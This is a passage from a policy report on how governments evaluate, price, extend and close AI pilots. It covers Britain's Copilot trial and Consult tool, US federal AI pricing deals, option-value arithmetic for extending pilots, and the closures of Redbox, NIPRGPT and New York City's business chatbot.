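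The department warned that its results are not comparable with those of other departments, which used different methods. The differences are still informative. In the cross-government survey, people reported saving 19 minutes on presentations. The department's diaries showed a saving of 0.8 hours on presentations before the corrections and none after. The survey could not detect this kind of wasted output.

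Neither study shows that Copilot helped departments get more done. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity, but measuring productivity was not one of its key aims and it collected little data on it. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. Some users said they spent the time they saved on more strategic work, and others mentioned training sessions or a lunchtime walk.

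The department came close to a much better design. It gave about 30 percent of its licences to randomly chosen staff, so those not chosen could have served as a fair comparison group. Evaluators would have needed to track, for both groups, something the department already records, such as the time taken to answer correspondence. Instead, they used colleagues without licences only for interviews and the observed tasks, and collected no data from before the pilot.

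### Pennsylvania's 95 minutes

Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to about 175 state employees in 14 agencies in 2024. The governor's office reported the following March that they had saved an average of 95 minutes on each day they used it. That is nearly four times the British result, but most of the gap could come from the way the savings were counted, because the British respondents estimated their saving for an average day. About 30 percent of licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade used Copilot on a typical working day. If Pennsylvania's staff used ChatGPT equally often, their saving would average about 28 minutes across all working days.

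The Pennsylvania estimate also came from the participants themselves, with no matched group of colleagues working without ChatGPT. With 175 people, the state could learn which tasks staff found ChatGPT useful for and what training they needed, but not much about the effects of giving it to the whole workforce.

### Checking Consult against human readers

A tool is easier to evaluate when it does one task that people already do. Consult, from the Incubator for AI, finds the main themes in the responses to a public consultation and labels each response with the themes it mentions. The team's *Insights* page summarises four evaluations.

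| Consultation | Responses | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | over 2,000 | Experts also reviewed every response by hand | Little effect on the ranking of themes |
| Independent Water Commission | over 50,000 | Reviewers could change Consult's labels | No changes for 64 to 69 percent of responses |
| Department for Work and Pensions, benefit reform | over 85,000 | 125 reviewers could change the labels | Themes unchanged for 73 percent; no evidence of bias |
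| DSIT, digital inclusion | 800 | Policy teams judged the labels | Faster identification of themes, but staff still had to read everything to write the report |

The Scottish design is the most informative because the evaluators could compare Consult with the experts' manual review. It measured the right thing for a minister who wants to know what most people said. Someone looking for the one response that spots a legal flaw would need a different test, because the ranking of themes can stay the same even if Consult mislabels many individual responses.

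The figures for unchanged labels are harder to interpret. Reviewers in the benefits consultation took 19 seconds per response, and someone with thousands more to check may leave a plausible label as it is. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, so 100 percent agreement is unrealistic. In the water evaluation, at least one reviewer chose exactly the same themes as Consult for 83 percent of responses, but such a match becomes more likely as the number of reviewers increases.

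The time saving is real, at least for the labelling. At 19 seconds each, 85,000 responses take about 450 hours, or 12 weeks' work for one person. DSIT's experience suggests that the saving on a whole consultation is smaller, because someone still has to read the responses and write the report.

The team that built Consult also published its evaluations, so it had an interest in the results, although it did report unflattering ones. For example, experts in the Scottish trial found approving the themes mentally demanding. The Incubator also reported that Extract could roughly halve the time councils spend digitising planning records but was not suitable for use without human correction. It based this on research with over 30 planning authorities and more than 400 records.

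### Volunteers and unusual places

Volunteers made up about 70 percent of the Copilot users at the Department for Business and Trade. About 35 percent of them returned a usable diary, compared with about 18 percent of the staff whom the department chose at random. The evaluators found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups and decided not to weight the results. But the random group's results came only from the fifth who returned usable diaries, about 54 people. They are weak evidence about the other four-fifths, who may have found Copilot useless or never opened it.

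Even with so many volunteers, only 64 percent of licence holders used Copilot in an average week. That share would presumably be lower if every employee had a licence, but each licence would cost about the same. A pilot with many volunteers can therefore overstate the value per licence, even if they all report their own savings truthfully.

Choosing favourable sites can distort results in the same way. An American trial of neck artery surgery accepted only surgeons with excellent safety records, and initially rejected 40 percent of applicants. Across 46 sets of operations published over the following five years, the death rate was eight times higher than in the trial. *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations* (Vaganay, 2016) describes this case and asks whether British welfare officials had done something similar.

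One study covered 68 employment pilots that the Department for Work and Pensions and its predecessors commissioned in England between 1997 and 2010, spread across 40 jobcentre districts. Districts that were better at moving people into work were no more likely to be selected. But a southern district's odds of selection were 38 to 47 percent lower than a northern one's, after allowing for other differences, and districts with more benefit claimants were more likely to host a pilot. Birmingham and Solihull hosted 26 pilots, while Hampshire and the Isle of Wight hosted 5.

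These choices may have been sensible, since a scheme for unemployed people needs places where many people are unemployed. But the average pilot covered only a fifth of the districts. Of the 68 sets of evaluation reports, only 13 discussed whether those districts were representative of the country, and only 20 explained how officials had chosen them. District managers could often bid to take part, so their enthusiasm may have influenced the results, even though past performance did not. Vaganay could not tell from the selection patterns whether the pilots overstated or understated what the schemes would achieve nationally.

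The Copilot trial had a similar weakness, because its twelve organisations had volunteered and each had committed to at least 1,000 licences. Departments with messy files, old software or sceptical managers may have stayed away, and these would be the hardest places for a national roll-out. Where a pilot takes place matters even more for some AI tools. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at the federal disaster agency FEMA described a system that assessed damage from aerial images. It had difficulty distinguishing types of home, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images.

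### A product that changes during the test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI product can change during a pilot. Microsoft added features to Copilot during the British trial, including agents, which are assistants that a department can connect to its own data and documents. Several departments were eager to use agents, but the Government Digital Service left them out of its analysis because they had arrived partway through. Microsoft also renamed part of the product, and some departments had trouble keeping up with the changes. The findings came out five months after the trial ended and described a version that Microsoft had already updated.

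An agency that took up OpenAI's introductory offer in August 2025 had the same problem on a longer timescale. When the agency had to decide on renewal a year later, OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Results from the older model might understate what the new one could do, or overstate it for a particular job, because an update can break something that used to work. Even without an update, accuracy can decline through what engineers call model drift, as the documents or questions a system receives come to differ from those in its training data.

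An agency can check whether a pilot's results still hold by keeping a fixed set of tasks from the pilot and running them again on each new version of the model. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government, does something like this on USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. GSA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they run the same tests on the leading models over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

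Retesting covers only the model. A pilot's findings about people, such as how much training they need and whether they check the output, probably stay valid for longer. At the Department for Business and Trade, Copilot users who spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied than the rest, but formal training sessions made little difference. A better model would not make this finding obsolete straight away. However, the self-taught users may have been more satisfied because the keenest users chose to practise.

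### Trial prices and full prices

A pilot can measure benefits accurately and still mislead if it runs at a temporary price. GSA (2025) announced in August that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of the chatbot, for $1 for a year. Under an existing contract the price had been $191 per user, or $191,000 for an agency with 1,000 users, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Anthropic agreed to the same $1 price within days, according to NDTV Profit. By September, xAI was offering its Grok models for 42 cents per agency, according to GSA (2025).

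Usage-based pricing replaced OpenAI's $1 offer on 1 October 2026. Under the new agreement, agencies have no minimum order and get a 50 percent discount on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company has waived the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. The terms last until the end of 2028.

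How much this matters depends on what staff do with the tool. Suppose an agency's staff cost $60 an hour and each save 26 minutes a day, the figure from the British survey. The agency counts only a tenth of that time, because it can't show that the rest turned into useful work. Over 220 working days, the benefit is about $570 per person. Training and support cost $150 per person, and the tokens would cost $200 at list price, close to the price of the old subscription.

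Now suppose staff also start giving multi-step jobs to AI agents, which doubles the benefit to $1,140 but uses ten times as many tokens. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that such work routinely takes 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a simple chatbot query, according to Zee News' *McKinsey flags looming AI spending surge for US agencies*. The net benefit per person per year would be:

| Use | Trial price (almost $0) | 50 percent discount | List price |
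|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | +$420 | +$320 | +$220 |
| Chat and agents | +$990 | −$10 | −$1,010 |

At the trial price, agents make the pilot look more than twice as good. At the discounted price, the pilot with agents narrowly fails, and at list price the agency loses about $1,000 per person. Simple chat passes at all three prices. Most of these inputs are invented, and good agents might save far more than double the time. But whenever heavier use of AI adds more to the token bill than to the benefit, the trial price hides the problem.

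A nearly free trial also gives staff no reason to use the tool sparingly, so their use during the pilot is a poor guide to how much they would use it under a budget. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, said in November 2026 that companies had begun to limit how many tokens employees could use each day and that federal agencies were now doing the same. He expected the end of introductory prices to slow federal AI use over the following eight to ten months, ExecutiveGov reported.

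Falling prices could make some of the failing projects viable. McKinsey estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI capability falls roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, the agents in the example would pass easily at list price after a year. But this only helps agencies that are content with last year's capability, and many are not. In a McKinsey survey of 120 companies, 93 percent had exceeded their planned AI budgets because use grew faster than prices fell. McKinsey has an interest here because it advises agencies on this kind of spending, but its advice to forecast costs at post-subsidy prices is sound. An agency that plans to run a service beyond 2028 should use the list price in its business case.

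Sellers also learn from cheap pilots. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected companies to base renewal prices on usage during the promotional period. He welcomed this as more transparent pricing. It also lets a company see how heavily an agency relies on its product before they negotiate.

GSA says its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. It did not explain how it calculated the savings when it announced the new deal. If it compared the special prices with normal ones, the total measures the size of the discounts, including discounts on accounts that nobody opened. The 3.5 million figure measures access rather than use, and it covers all the companies in the programme.

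### What agencies know about their costs

GAO interviewed officials at five agencies and examined 13 AI purchases in depth at four of them. Officials at all five said they found AI costs hard to understand and were unsure how companies price licences and services. GAO did not measure how far bills had exceeded forecasts. Its 13 cases are not a representative sample, though some of the buyers were large and experienced.

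The Army wanted AI targeting for a new infantry combat vehicle and received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Across the fleet, the fees would have come to more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposals and is looking for a cheaper arrangement. The problem could have been missed in a pilot with five vehicles, where the fees would have been only $1.5 million a year.

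Officials on another Army project told GAO that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the cost of the computers and cloud services needed to run it. They added that buyers used to purchasing hardware find it hard to predict how these costs will change. An agency can therefore find after a successful pilot that it cannot afford the service.

How an agency pays also determines which mistakes are expensive. GSA chose usage-based pricing for USAi because it expected most employees to use the platform only lightly. The Copilot logs at the Department for Business and Trade fit this expectation, since about 70 percent of licence holders did not use the tool on a typical working day. A department with per-person licences pays for those unused days, while one with usage-based pricing risks an unexpectedly high bill. Justin Herman of Cognition, which makes AI coding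 tools, argued at the event where Thomas spoke that consumption-based contracts tend to increase consumption. He recommended fixed prices tied to results.

Before the Copilot results came out, Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues (2025) explained in *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* that Britain's Department for Business and Trade would weigh Copilot's benefits against its costs. The department would also compare Copilot with its own version of Redbox through staff who had access to both, which is the comparison a department needs when choosing between building and buying. The value-for-money assessment was still under way when the department published its Copilot evaluation in August 2025.

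In January 2023, the US Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. The tool had not yet reached full use, and officials judged that it did not improve on existing ones enough to justify the extra cost. They did not write down what they had learned, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. GAO found that the department had no rule requiring them to, and neither did GSA, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security.

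## When is it worth extending a pilot instead of deciding now?

When the evidence from a pilot is weak, officials can ask for another year. An extension is worthwhile only if it could change their decision and what they learn is worth more than the year costs. Economists developed ways to judge this decades ago for factories, oil wells and research projects.

### The value of waiting

The economist Jinhua Zhao gives a simple example in lecture slides at Iowa State University. A project costs $84 and will pay either $15 or $5 a year forever, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the average payment of $10 a year is worth $100, so investing today brings an expected profit of $16. An investor who waits a year to learn the payment can invest only if it is $15, for a profit of $66. Because that profit comes a year later and only half the time, waiting is worth $30 today. The difference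 of $14 is option value, the worth of being able to decide later with better information.

The usual rule is to invest whenever the expected benefits exceed the costs. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that this rule does not properly account for the value of being able to wait when an investor can delay a project but cannot undo it. Pindyck, who later set out the theory with Avinash Dixit in *Investment under Uncertainty*, argues that the investor should count the loss of this option as part of the cost. By this reasoning, a government should commit £10m to a permanent service only if it expects benefits worth noticeably more than £10m.

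The argument for extending a pilot holds only if officials can delay the decision, will learn something while they wait, and cannot easily recover the money once they have spent it.

### Paying to find out

Unlike Zhao's investor, who learns the truth just by waiting, a government has to pay for the information it gets from a pilot. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when paying for information is worthwhile in a project with a series of stages. The funder pays for each stage as it comes, learns more about the final benefit, and can stop at any time.

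The option to stop makes a project more attractive than it would be as an all-or-nothing commitment. An oil company that expects drilling a field to lose money on average may still be right to pay for a cheap seismic test, because it will drill only if the results are encouraging.

Let C be the expected cost of finishing the project, μ the expected benefit at the end, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. The funder should continue if and only if

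C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of Y that are at least as large as μ.

Suppose finishing a project would cost £4m and the expected benefit is £2m. A funder who had to decide once and for all would stop. But if σ is £5m, the right-hand side is about £5.3m, so the funder should pay for the next stage. If σ is £2m, the right-hand side is about £3.1m, and the funder should stop. When σ is more than about 1.25 times C, continuing can make sense even if the expected benefit is negative, since the funder can abandon the project before suffering the loss.

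The formula assumes that σ falls in proportion to the remaining cost and that news arrives in small pieces. Roberts and Weitzman say that sudden breakthroughs need a different analysis. A commercial AI product release can be news of this kind, so the formula is a poor guide to that risk.

Most AI pilots are closer to another case in the same paper, in which the funder could launch at any time and more testing is optional. Roberts and Weitzman's example is a company unsure how consumers will react to a new product. The company should launch if the expected benefit is above an upper threshold, drop the product if it is below a lower one, and keep testing in between. The gap between the thresholds widens when the benefits are more uncertain or testing is cheaper. If launching and dropping look equally good, the company should seek more information, whatever the research costs. This last result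 assumes the company can buy research in tiny amounts. A department usually has to fund a pilot team for months at a time, so deciding now can be better even when the choice is close.

### Money already spent

Roberts and Weitzman's rule counts only the cost of finishing, not money already spent, which economists call a sunk cost. Past spending can still matter indirectly. A project that is 90 percent complete has little left to pay for, so even a modest benefit may justify finishing it.

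People are often more willing to fund a project if they have already spent money on it. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that had nearly finished developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last $1 million of the budget to finish. In a version where the company had not yet spent anything on the plane, only 10 of 60 said they would spend the $1 million. A government with its own chatbot faces a similar choice when a better commercial one appears.

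Arkes and Blumer thought that people did not want to appear wasteful. Barry Staw, who studied how organisations make decisions, concluded from a 1976 experiment that people keep investing partly to justify their earlier decisions. Business students divided research money between parts of a company and then learned how their choice had turned out. Those whose choice had done badly gave that part more money in the next round than students who had inherited the same bad choice.

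These were hypothetical decisions with no real money at stake, and officials also have political reasons to continue pilots. ARPA-E's record is more reassuring, but Staw's result suggests an easy precaution, which is to let someone who did not approve the original pilot decide whether to extend it.

### An illustration

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A permanent AI service would cost £10m, and there is a 40 percent chance that it would be worth £30m and a 60 percent chance that it would be worth only £2m. Building it now has an expected value of

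0.4 × £30m + 0.6 × £2m − £10m = £3.2m.

Instead, the government could spend £2m on another year of piloting that reveals the truth. It would then build only in the good case, for a gain of £20m. With a discount of 5 percent for the delay, extending is worth

0.4 × £20m ÷ 1.05 − £2m = £5.6m.

The extra year is worth £2.4m more than building now, because it removes the 60 percent chance of losing £8m.

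Real pilots are less reliable than this, partly because participants may be keen volunteers and time savings may be guesses. Suppose a pilot gives the right result only 80 percent of the time. There is then a 32 percent chance that it correctly favours building and a 12 percent chance that it wrongly does. Extending is worth (0.32 × £20m − 0.12 × £8m) ÷ 1.05 − £2m, or about £3.18m, which is no better than building now.

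A second extension of the same quality would be worse than the first. If the first gave an unfavourable result, the chance of success falls to one in seven, and another year would lose £1.1m on average. If the result was favourable, the chance rises to 73 percent, and building immediately is better than waiting a year, even for perfect evidence. A government with these figures might reasonably extend once but could not justify extending again.

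Suppose there is a probability h that a commercial product will make the state's version pointless within the year. If the government is still piloting when that happens, it has lost £2m. If it has already built the service, it gets only one of three equal years of benefit.

The government could also pause the project by closing the pilot, keeping the code and findings, and deciding in a year whether to build. The table gives the expected value of each choice in millions of pounds, with permanent closure worth zero. It assumes that restarting a paused project costs nothing.

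| h | Build now | Extend, perfect evidence | Extend, 80 percent accurate | Pause for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | −3.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

Extending a pilot that gives perfect evidence beats closing it only when h is below about 0.74. Building now loses money once h exceeds about 0.36. Pausing does better than an 80 percent accurate pilot in every row except the first, because the department learns at no cost whether the product has arrived. Pausing has less of an advantage if the team disperses and the department has to recruit and train another.

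A break clause also helps, because a department that spends the £2m evenly over the year and stops as soon as the product appears saves half the money on average. Extending with perfect evidence is then better than closing as long as h is below about 0.85.

### What the result depends on

The discount rate hardly matters, since the extended pilot would still be worth £5.3m at 10 percent. With perfect evidence and no commercial threat, extending is also the best choice for any chance of success between about 11 and 67 percent. Four other assumptions matter much more.

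- **Accuracy.** The extra year has to be right slightly more than 80 percent of the time to beat building now. If nobody plans a comparison group, another year may just produce a larger version of the same survey.
- **A threat that lasts only one year.** Rivals will keep releasing products after the service opens. If the same probability applies every year, extending beats closing only while h is below about 0.42, and building now loses money above about 0.27.
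- **Money the government can't get back.** Suppose the £10m is really three equal annual payments that the government can stop. It can then open the service, learn the truth in the first year and cancel if the results are poor. That is worth about £6m, slightly more than the extended pilot.
- **Benefits that arrive late but in full.** If the need for the service will end in three years whatever happens, a year of piloting uses up a third of the benefit. Extending is then worth £1.8m, and building now is better.

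The third assumption is often false for AI services built on rented models. When it is false, a department can treat the first year of the real service as the test, provided it signs contracts it can leave and tells users that the service might close.

### How soon could a commercial product take over?

Nobody has measured h, but there is good evidence on how fast the technology is changing. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness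 check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly software problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people and less clearly defined goals, and AI agents do worse on that kind of work. A tenfold rise in time horizons therefore doesn't necessarily make government tools obsolete.

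OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses figures from the company's own researchers, estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That is fast progress, but far less than METR's latest horizons of up to 27 hours would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing.

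This dispute matters less for simple tools. Commercial models can already draft and summarise, so how soon a product replaces a pilot assistant that does this depends mainly on security approval, price and access to the department's files. Better models are more likely to make a pilot obsolete if its engineers wrote special code to make up for a weak model, since the next model may not need that code.

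Progress may also be speeding up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds a clear acceleration on several measures, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with hard-to-verify answers. Advising on a complicated benefit claim is probably such a task.

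Prices are falling quickly too. The median price of a million tokens dropped from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), but that median covers models of very different quality. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by tracking the cost of reaching a given test score, which fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. McKinsey's tenfold estimate is at the top of that range. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning.

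Commercial products with last year's abilities soon become cheap, so a state tool whose main advantage is its low cost can lose that advantage within a year. But if the state tool runs on the same rented models, it gets cheaper too, so a fall in model prices alone doesn't favour the commercial product.

The Air Force's NIPRGPT chatbot allows a rough check on h. The Pentagon launched a replacement 18 months after the pilot opened. If half of all general-purpose pilots were replaced within 18 months, h would be about 0.37. In the version of the example where the threat returns every year, building now would lose money at that value, and a perfect extra year would be only just worth its cost. But NIPRGPT is a single case, and it is known because a product overtook it, so 0.37 is probably too high for pilots in general.

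For plain chat and drafting, h is now close to 1, since American agencies can already buy several such products at a discount. For a tool tied to records or rules that only government handles, such as Extract, which works on old planning documents, 0.1 to 0.3 seems a reasonable guess, and an extension can easily be worthwhile at that level. Companies will get better at reading old maps, but they have less reason to build the rest of the service for a few hundred councils.

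### When nobody can price the benefits

One objection is that the £30m is made up. A chatbot that helps people understand their tax or benefits may spare them worry and wasted phone calls, but there is no market price for either of those gains.

Officials often don't need an exact figure for the value of success, because a wide range of values can lead to the same decision. In the example with perfect evidence and no commercial threat, extending is the best choice if success is worth between about £15m and £157m, so someone who thinks £30m is three times too low should still extend. Officials only have to judge whether the benefit falls within that range, which they can express in more familiar terms. For a service with a million users over three years, £15m is £5 per user per year.

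This helps much less when the pilot is unreliable. If its verdict is right 80 percent of the time, the range shrinks to about £20m to £30m, and a modest disagreement about value can change the answer. Benefits that are hard to price are often also hard to observe, as they were in the Medicare pilots. In that case, a longer test doesn't help without better data.

The objection is strongest when delay does lasting harm. Someone who misses a benefit this year because nobody explained it may never receive that money, and the 5 percent discount in the example doesn't account for that loss. Officials should add it to the cost of the extra year, or offer the service more widely while they keep testing it.

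## Why have governments closed AI pilots?

Commercial products replaced two of the most widely used government AI pilots, Redbox in Britain and NIPRGPT in the US Air Force. Governments have closed other pilots for different reasons. New York City's chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, Britain's welfare department could not scale up its prototypes, and New Zealand's chatbot for small firms reached the end of its trial while the government was abolishing the agency that ran it. Officials rarely announced in advance what would make them close a pilot.

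### Redbox and the arrival of Copilot

The Incubator for AI closed Redbox because technology companies had begun to offer secure AI tools inside the software that officials already used, often as part of existing deals. Redbox had 5,330 users at its peak, according to a government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. By the time it closed, its users had held 150,000 chats containing 1.3 million messages, or about 25 chats per person. The government moved the Redbox engineers to other projects, such as tools for planning and probation.

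In its press release, the government supported its decision to end Redbox with the Copilot trial's survey estimate, given as two weeks saved a year, but the trial did not compare the two products. DSIT had recorded in early 2025 that its evaluators were studying them together, but the government cited no results from that work when it ended Redbox. It also did not give Redbox's cost, so outsiders can't tell how much the closure saved.

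Closing Redbox could have been right even if it was the better tool. Suppose it saved each of its 5,330 users 25 minutes a day and Copilot saves them 20. Once everyone has Copilot, Redbox saves only five more minutes. At £30 an hour over 220 working days, those minutes are worth about £2.9 million a year, or £290,000 if only a tenth of the time turns into useful work. On the same one-tenth assumption, Redbox would be worth nearly £1.5 million a year without Copilot. A Redbox team costing £1 million a year would then have paid for itself before Copilot arrived and lost money afterwards. The inputs are invented, and the result depends on departments having Copilot anyway. If a department had to buy Copilot to replace Redbox, it would have to count the cost of the licences too.

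Redbox was also easy to replace because its builders had put only a thin layer of software around the rented models. This was probably good engineering, because detailed instructions to the model had led to confusing answers in unusual cases. But it meant that most of what users valued came from models that other companies could also build into office products, which had the advantage of direct access to people's email and files. The Department for Business and Trade, which kept its own version, moved towards specialised tools instead.

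### Parlex, Caddy and Medguard

Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told Parliament about the next closures in a letter dated 1 April 2026 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data*, 2026). The letter covered Redbox, which had already closed, and three more specialised tools.

Officials could use Parlex to predict how MPs and peers would react to a policy. The Incubator rolled it out to the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office in November 2025, and it had over 700 active users. Little evidence of its benefits was published. The Incubator's paper *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis* reported interviews with three users, who took one to three minutes to research a parliamentarian with Parlex and guessed that the job would otherwise have taken 30 to 60 minutes. Less than five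 months after the roll-out, Murray announced that DSIT had closed Parlex.

In March 2025 the Incubator had described Caddy, the Citizens Advice chatbot, on its *Insights* page as "transforming contact centres". Murray said newer platforms had superseded "several" of the tools, and that DSIT wanted to concentrate on "frontline big bets" and on replacing old government computer systems, which the department called its most urgent task.

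The first explanation fits Redbox and, to some extent, Parlex. A general chatbot can search debates if someone connects it to the parliamentary record, and the Incubator had published a connector that lets anyone do this with an existing AI model. The team also kept Lex, which gives AI models access to British legislation. So the work of putting public records into a form that AI models can search, which companies were less likely to do, lasted longer than the chat interface.

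The explanation is less convincing for Caddy and Medguard. An adviser helping someone with debts, or a pharmacist checking a medicine, needs reliable sources and some assurance that the answers are safe, and a general office assistant provides neither. DSIT may have had good evidence for closing both tools, but doing so seems inconsistent with Murray's reference to frontline priorities, since pharmacists and charity advisers work on the front line.

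In the same letter, Murray paused the Digital Sourcing Strategy, which would have explained when government should build its own technology and when it should buy. Global Government Forum reported that DSIT had expected to publish the strategy at the end of March 2026. The department therefore had not yet published it when it closed four tools it had built.

Murray kept Extract, for old planning documents, and Consult, for sorting consultation responses, because he judged their public impact to be highest. They also had better evidence than Parlex's three interviews, including figures for Consult that would help an official defend its budget. On the 50,000 responses to the water review, the Incubator compared Consult's labels with those of two groups of human reviewers, using the F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against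 the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. The processing took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results.

### NIPRGPT and the Army's early exit

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the chatbot NIPRGPT from commercial tools so that military staff would not paste sensitive information into public chatbots. It was free to every military service, and more than 80,000 people tried it in its first three months.

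The Army was the first to stop using NIPRGPT. On 17 April 2025 Gabriel Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's cloud agency, blocked it on Army networks. He could do this because each commander of an American military network decides which risks to accept. Software needs a security approval called an authorization to operate, and one service does not have to accept another's approval. A former Air Force adviser told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such a refusal was unusual but not unheard of. John Weiler, who has long campaigned for reform of Pentagon technology buying, called the block unprecedented.

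Chiulli gave several reasons. An Army survey had shown that soldiers were using experimental chatbots for work that he thought should run only on an approved Army system. The login page had so many warnings that users might not know what they were allowed to do. The Army also had to be able to find chat records requested under freedom of information law. He did not report a leak, so his security argument was based on possible risks.

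His other main reason was money. NIPRGPT ran on research funds, and Chiulli did not know when the Air Force would stop paying or who would fund a permanent service. Within weeks the Army had opened its own platform, run by the company Ask Sage, which charges for the number of tokens each person uses. The magazine's account of Ask Sage's advantages comes largely from Ask Sage's founder. But Chiulli was right to worry about relying on a free pilot, because the Air Force shut NIPRGPT down for everyone eight months after the block.

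The Air Force had always described NIPRGPT as a temporary bridge and planned to close it during 2026. After GenAI.mil launched, the Air Force's data and AI office moved the closure up to the day the current contract ended, which gave staff three weeks, over Christmas, to switch. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* describes a memo in which the office admitted that GenAI.mil might not meet every need and said it was working to find the gaps.

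AI companies had complained that the Air Force was wasting money on its own system when it could buy one. The Air Force replied, in effect, that lessons from NIPRGPT had shaped the later system's requirements, safeguards and rules, but it did not publish enough for outsiders to check this. If use by 700,000 people did show which tasks needed which safeguards, the Pentagon learned something useful before it committed to a system for the whole department.

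### GAMECHANGER moves to GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil later absorbed older tools, including GAMECHANGER, an AI-supported search engine covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) closed GAMECHANGER on 26 June 2026 and began moving its data into GenAI.mil, starting with the version of Google's Gemini there (CDAO, 2026). The office cited the defence secretary's January 2026 strategy, which required the department to adopt AI faster.

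The closure of GAMECHANGER, which was not a frontier AI pilot, shows how a general platform can absorb a specialised tool and keep its most important part, the documents. The documents will be useful only if the new search finds the right rule as reliably as the old one. CDAO gave users a beta version of the replacement on the day it shut GAMECHANGER and promised the full version later that summer, so people who relied on the tool had only unfinished software for some weeks.

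CDAO said that 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil in its first six months, more than twice as many as used NIPRGPT in 18 months. The figure counts everyone who has tried the platform, and the Pentagon's leaders were pressing staff to use it. It shows that a bought product can reach a whole department quickly, which NIPRGPT's funding might never have allowed, but it doesn't measure whether people do better work with it.

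### Illegal advice in New York City

New York City's chatbot is the clearest case of a closure over wrong answers. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners find and follow local rules. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that businesses following its advice would break the law. It told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers, and shops they could refuse cash, which the city had banned in 2020. It also got the minimum wage wrong.

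Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some of the answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online while the city tried to fix it. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in early 2026 that he would close it, calling it "functionally unusable". The city had spent nearly $600,000 building it.

Almost two years passed between the investigation and that announcement. The errors gave the city a reason to close the chatbot, but it decided to do so only after voters had elected a new mayor, and new mayors can end a predecessor's project more easily than the predecessor can. The city could have set a rule beforehand, such as taking the chatbot offline if lawyers found serious errors in more than 1% of its answers to a fixed list of questions. Britain's Government Digital Service was more careful with GOV.UK Chat, and measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and user trust before it widened access.

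A tool for the public needs a stricter test than one for staff. A civil servant who gets a bad summary from Redbox can check it against the document. A shopkeeper asks a chatbot about the law because she doesn't know the answer, and has good reason to believe what she reads on an official website.

### Prototypes that never scaled

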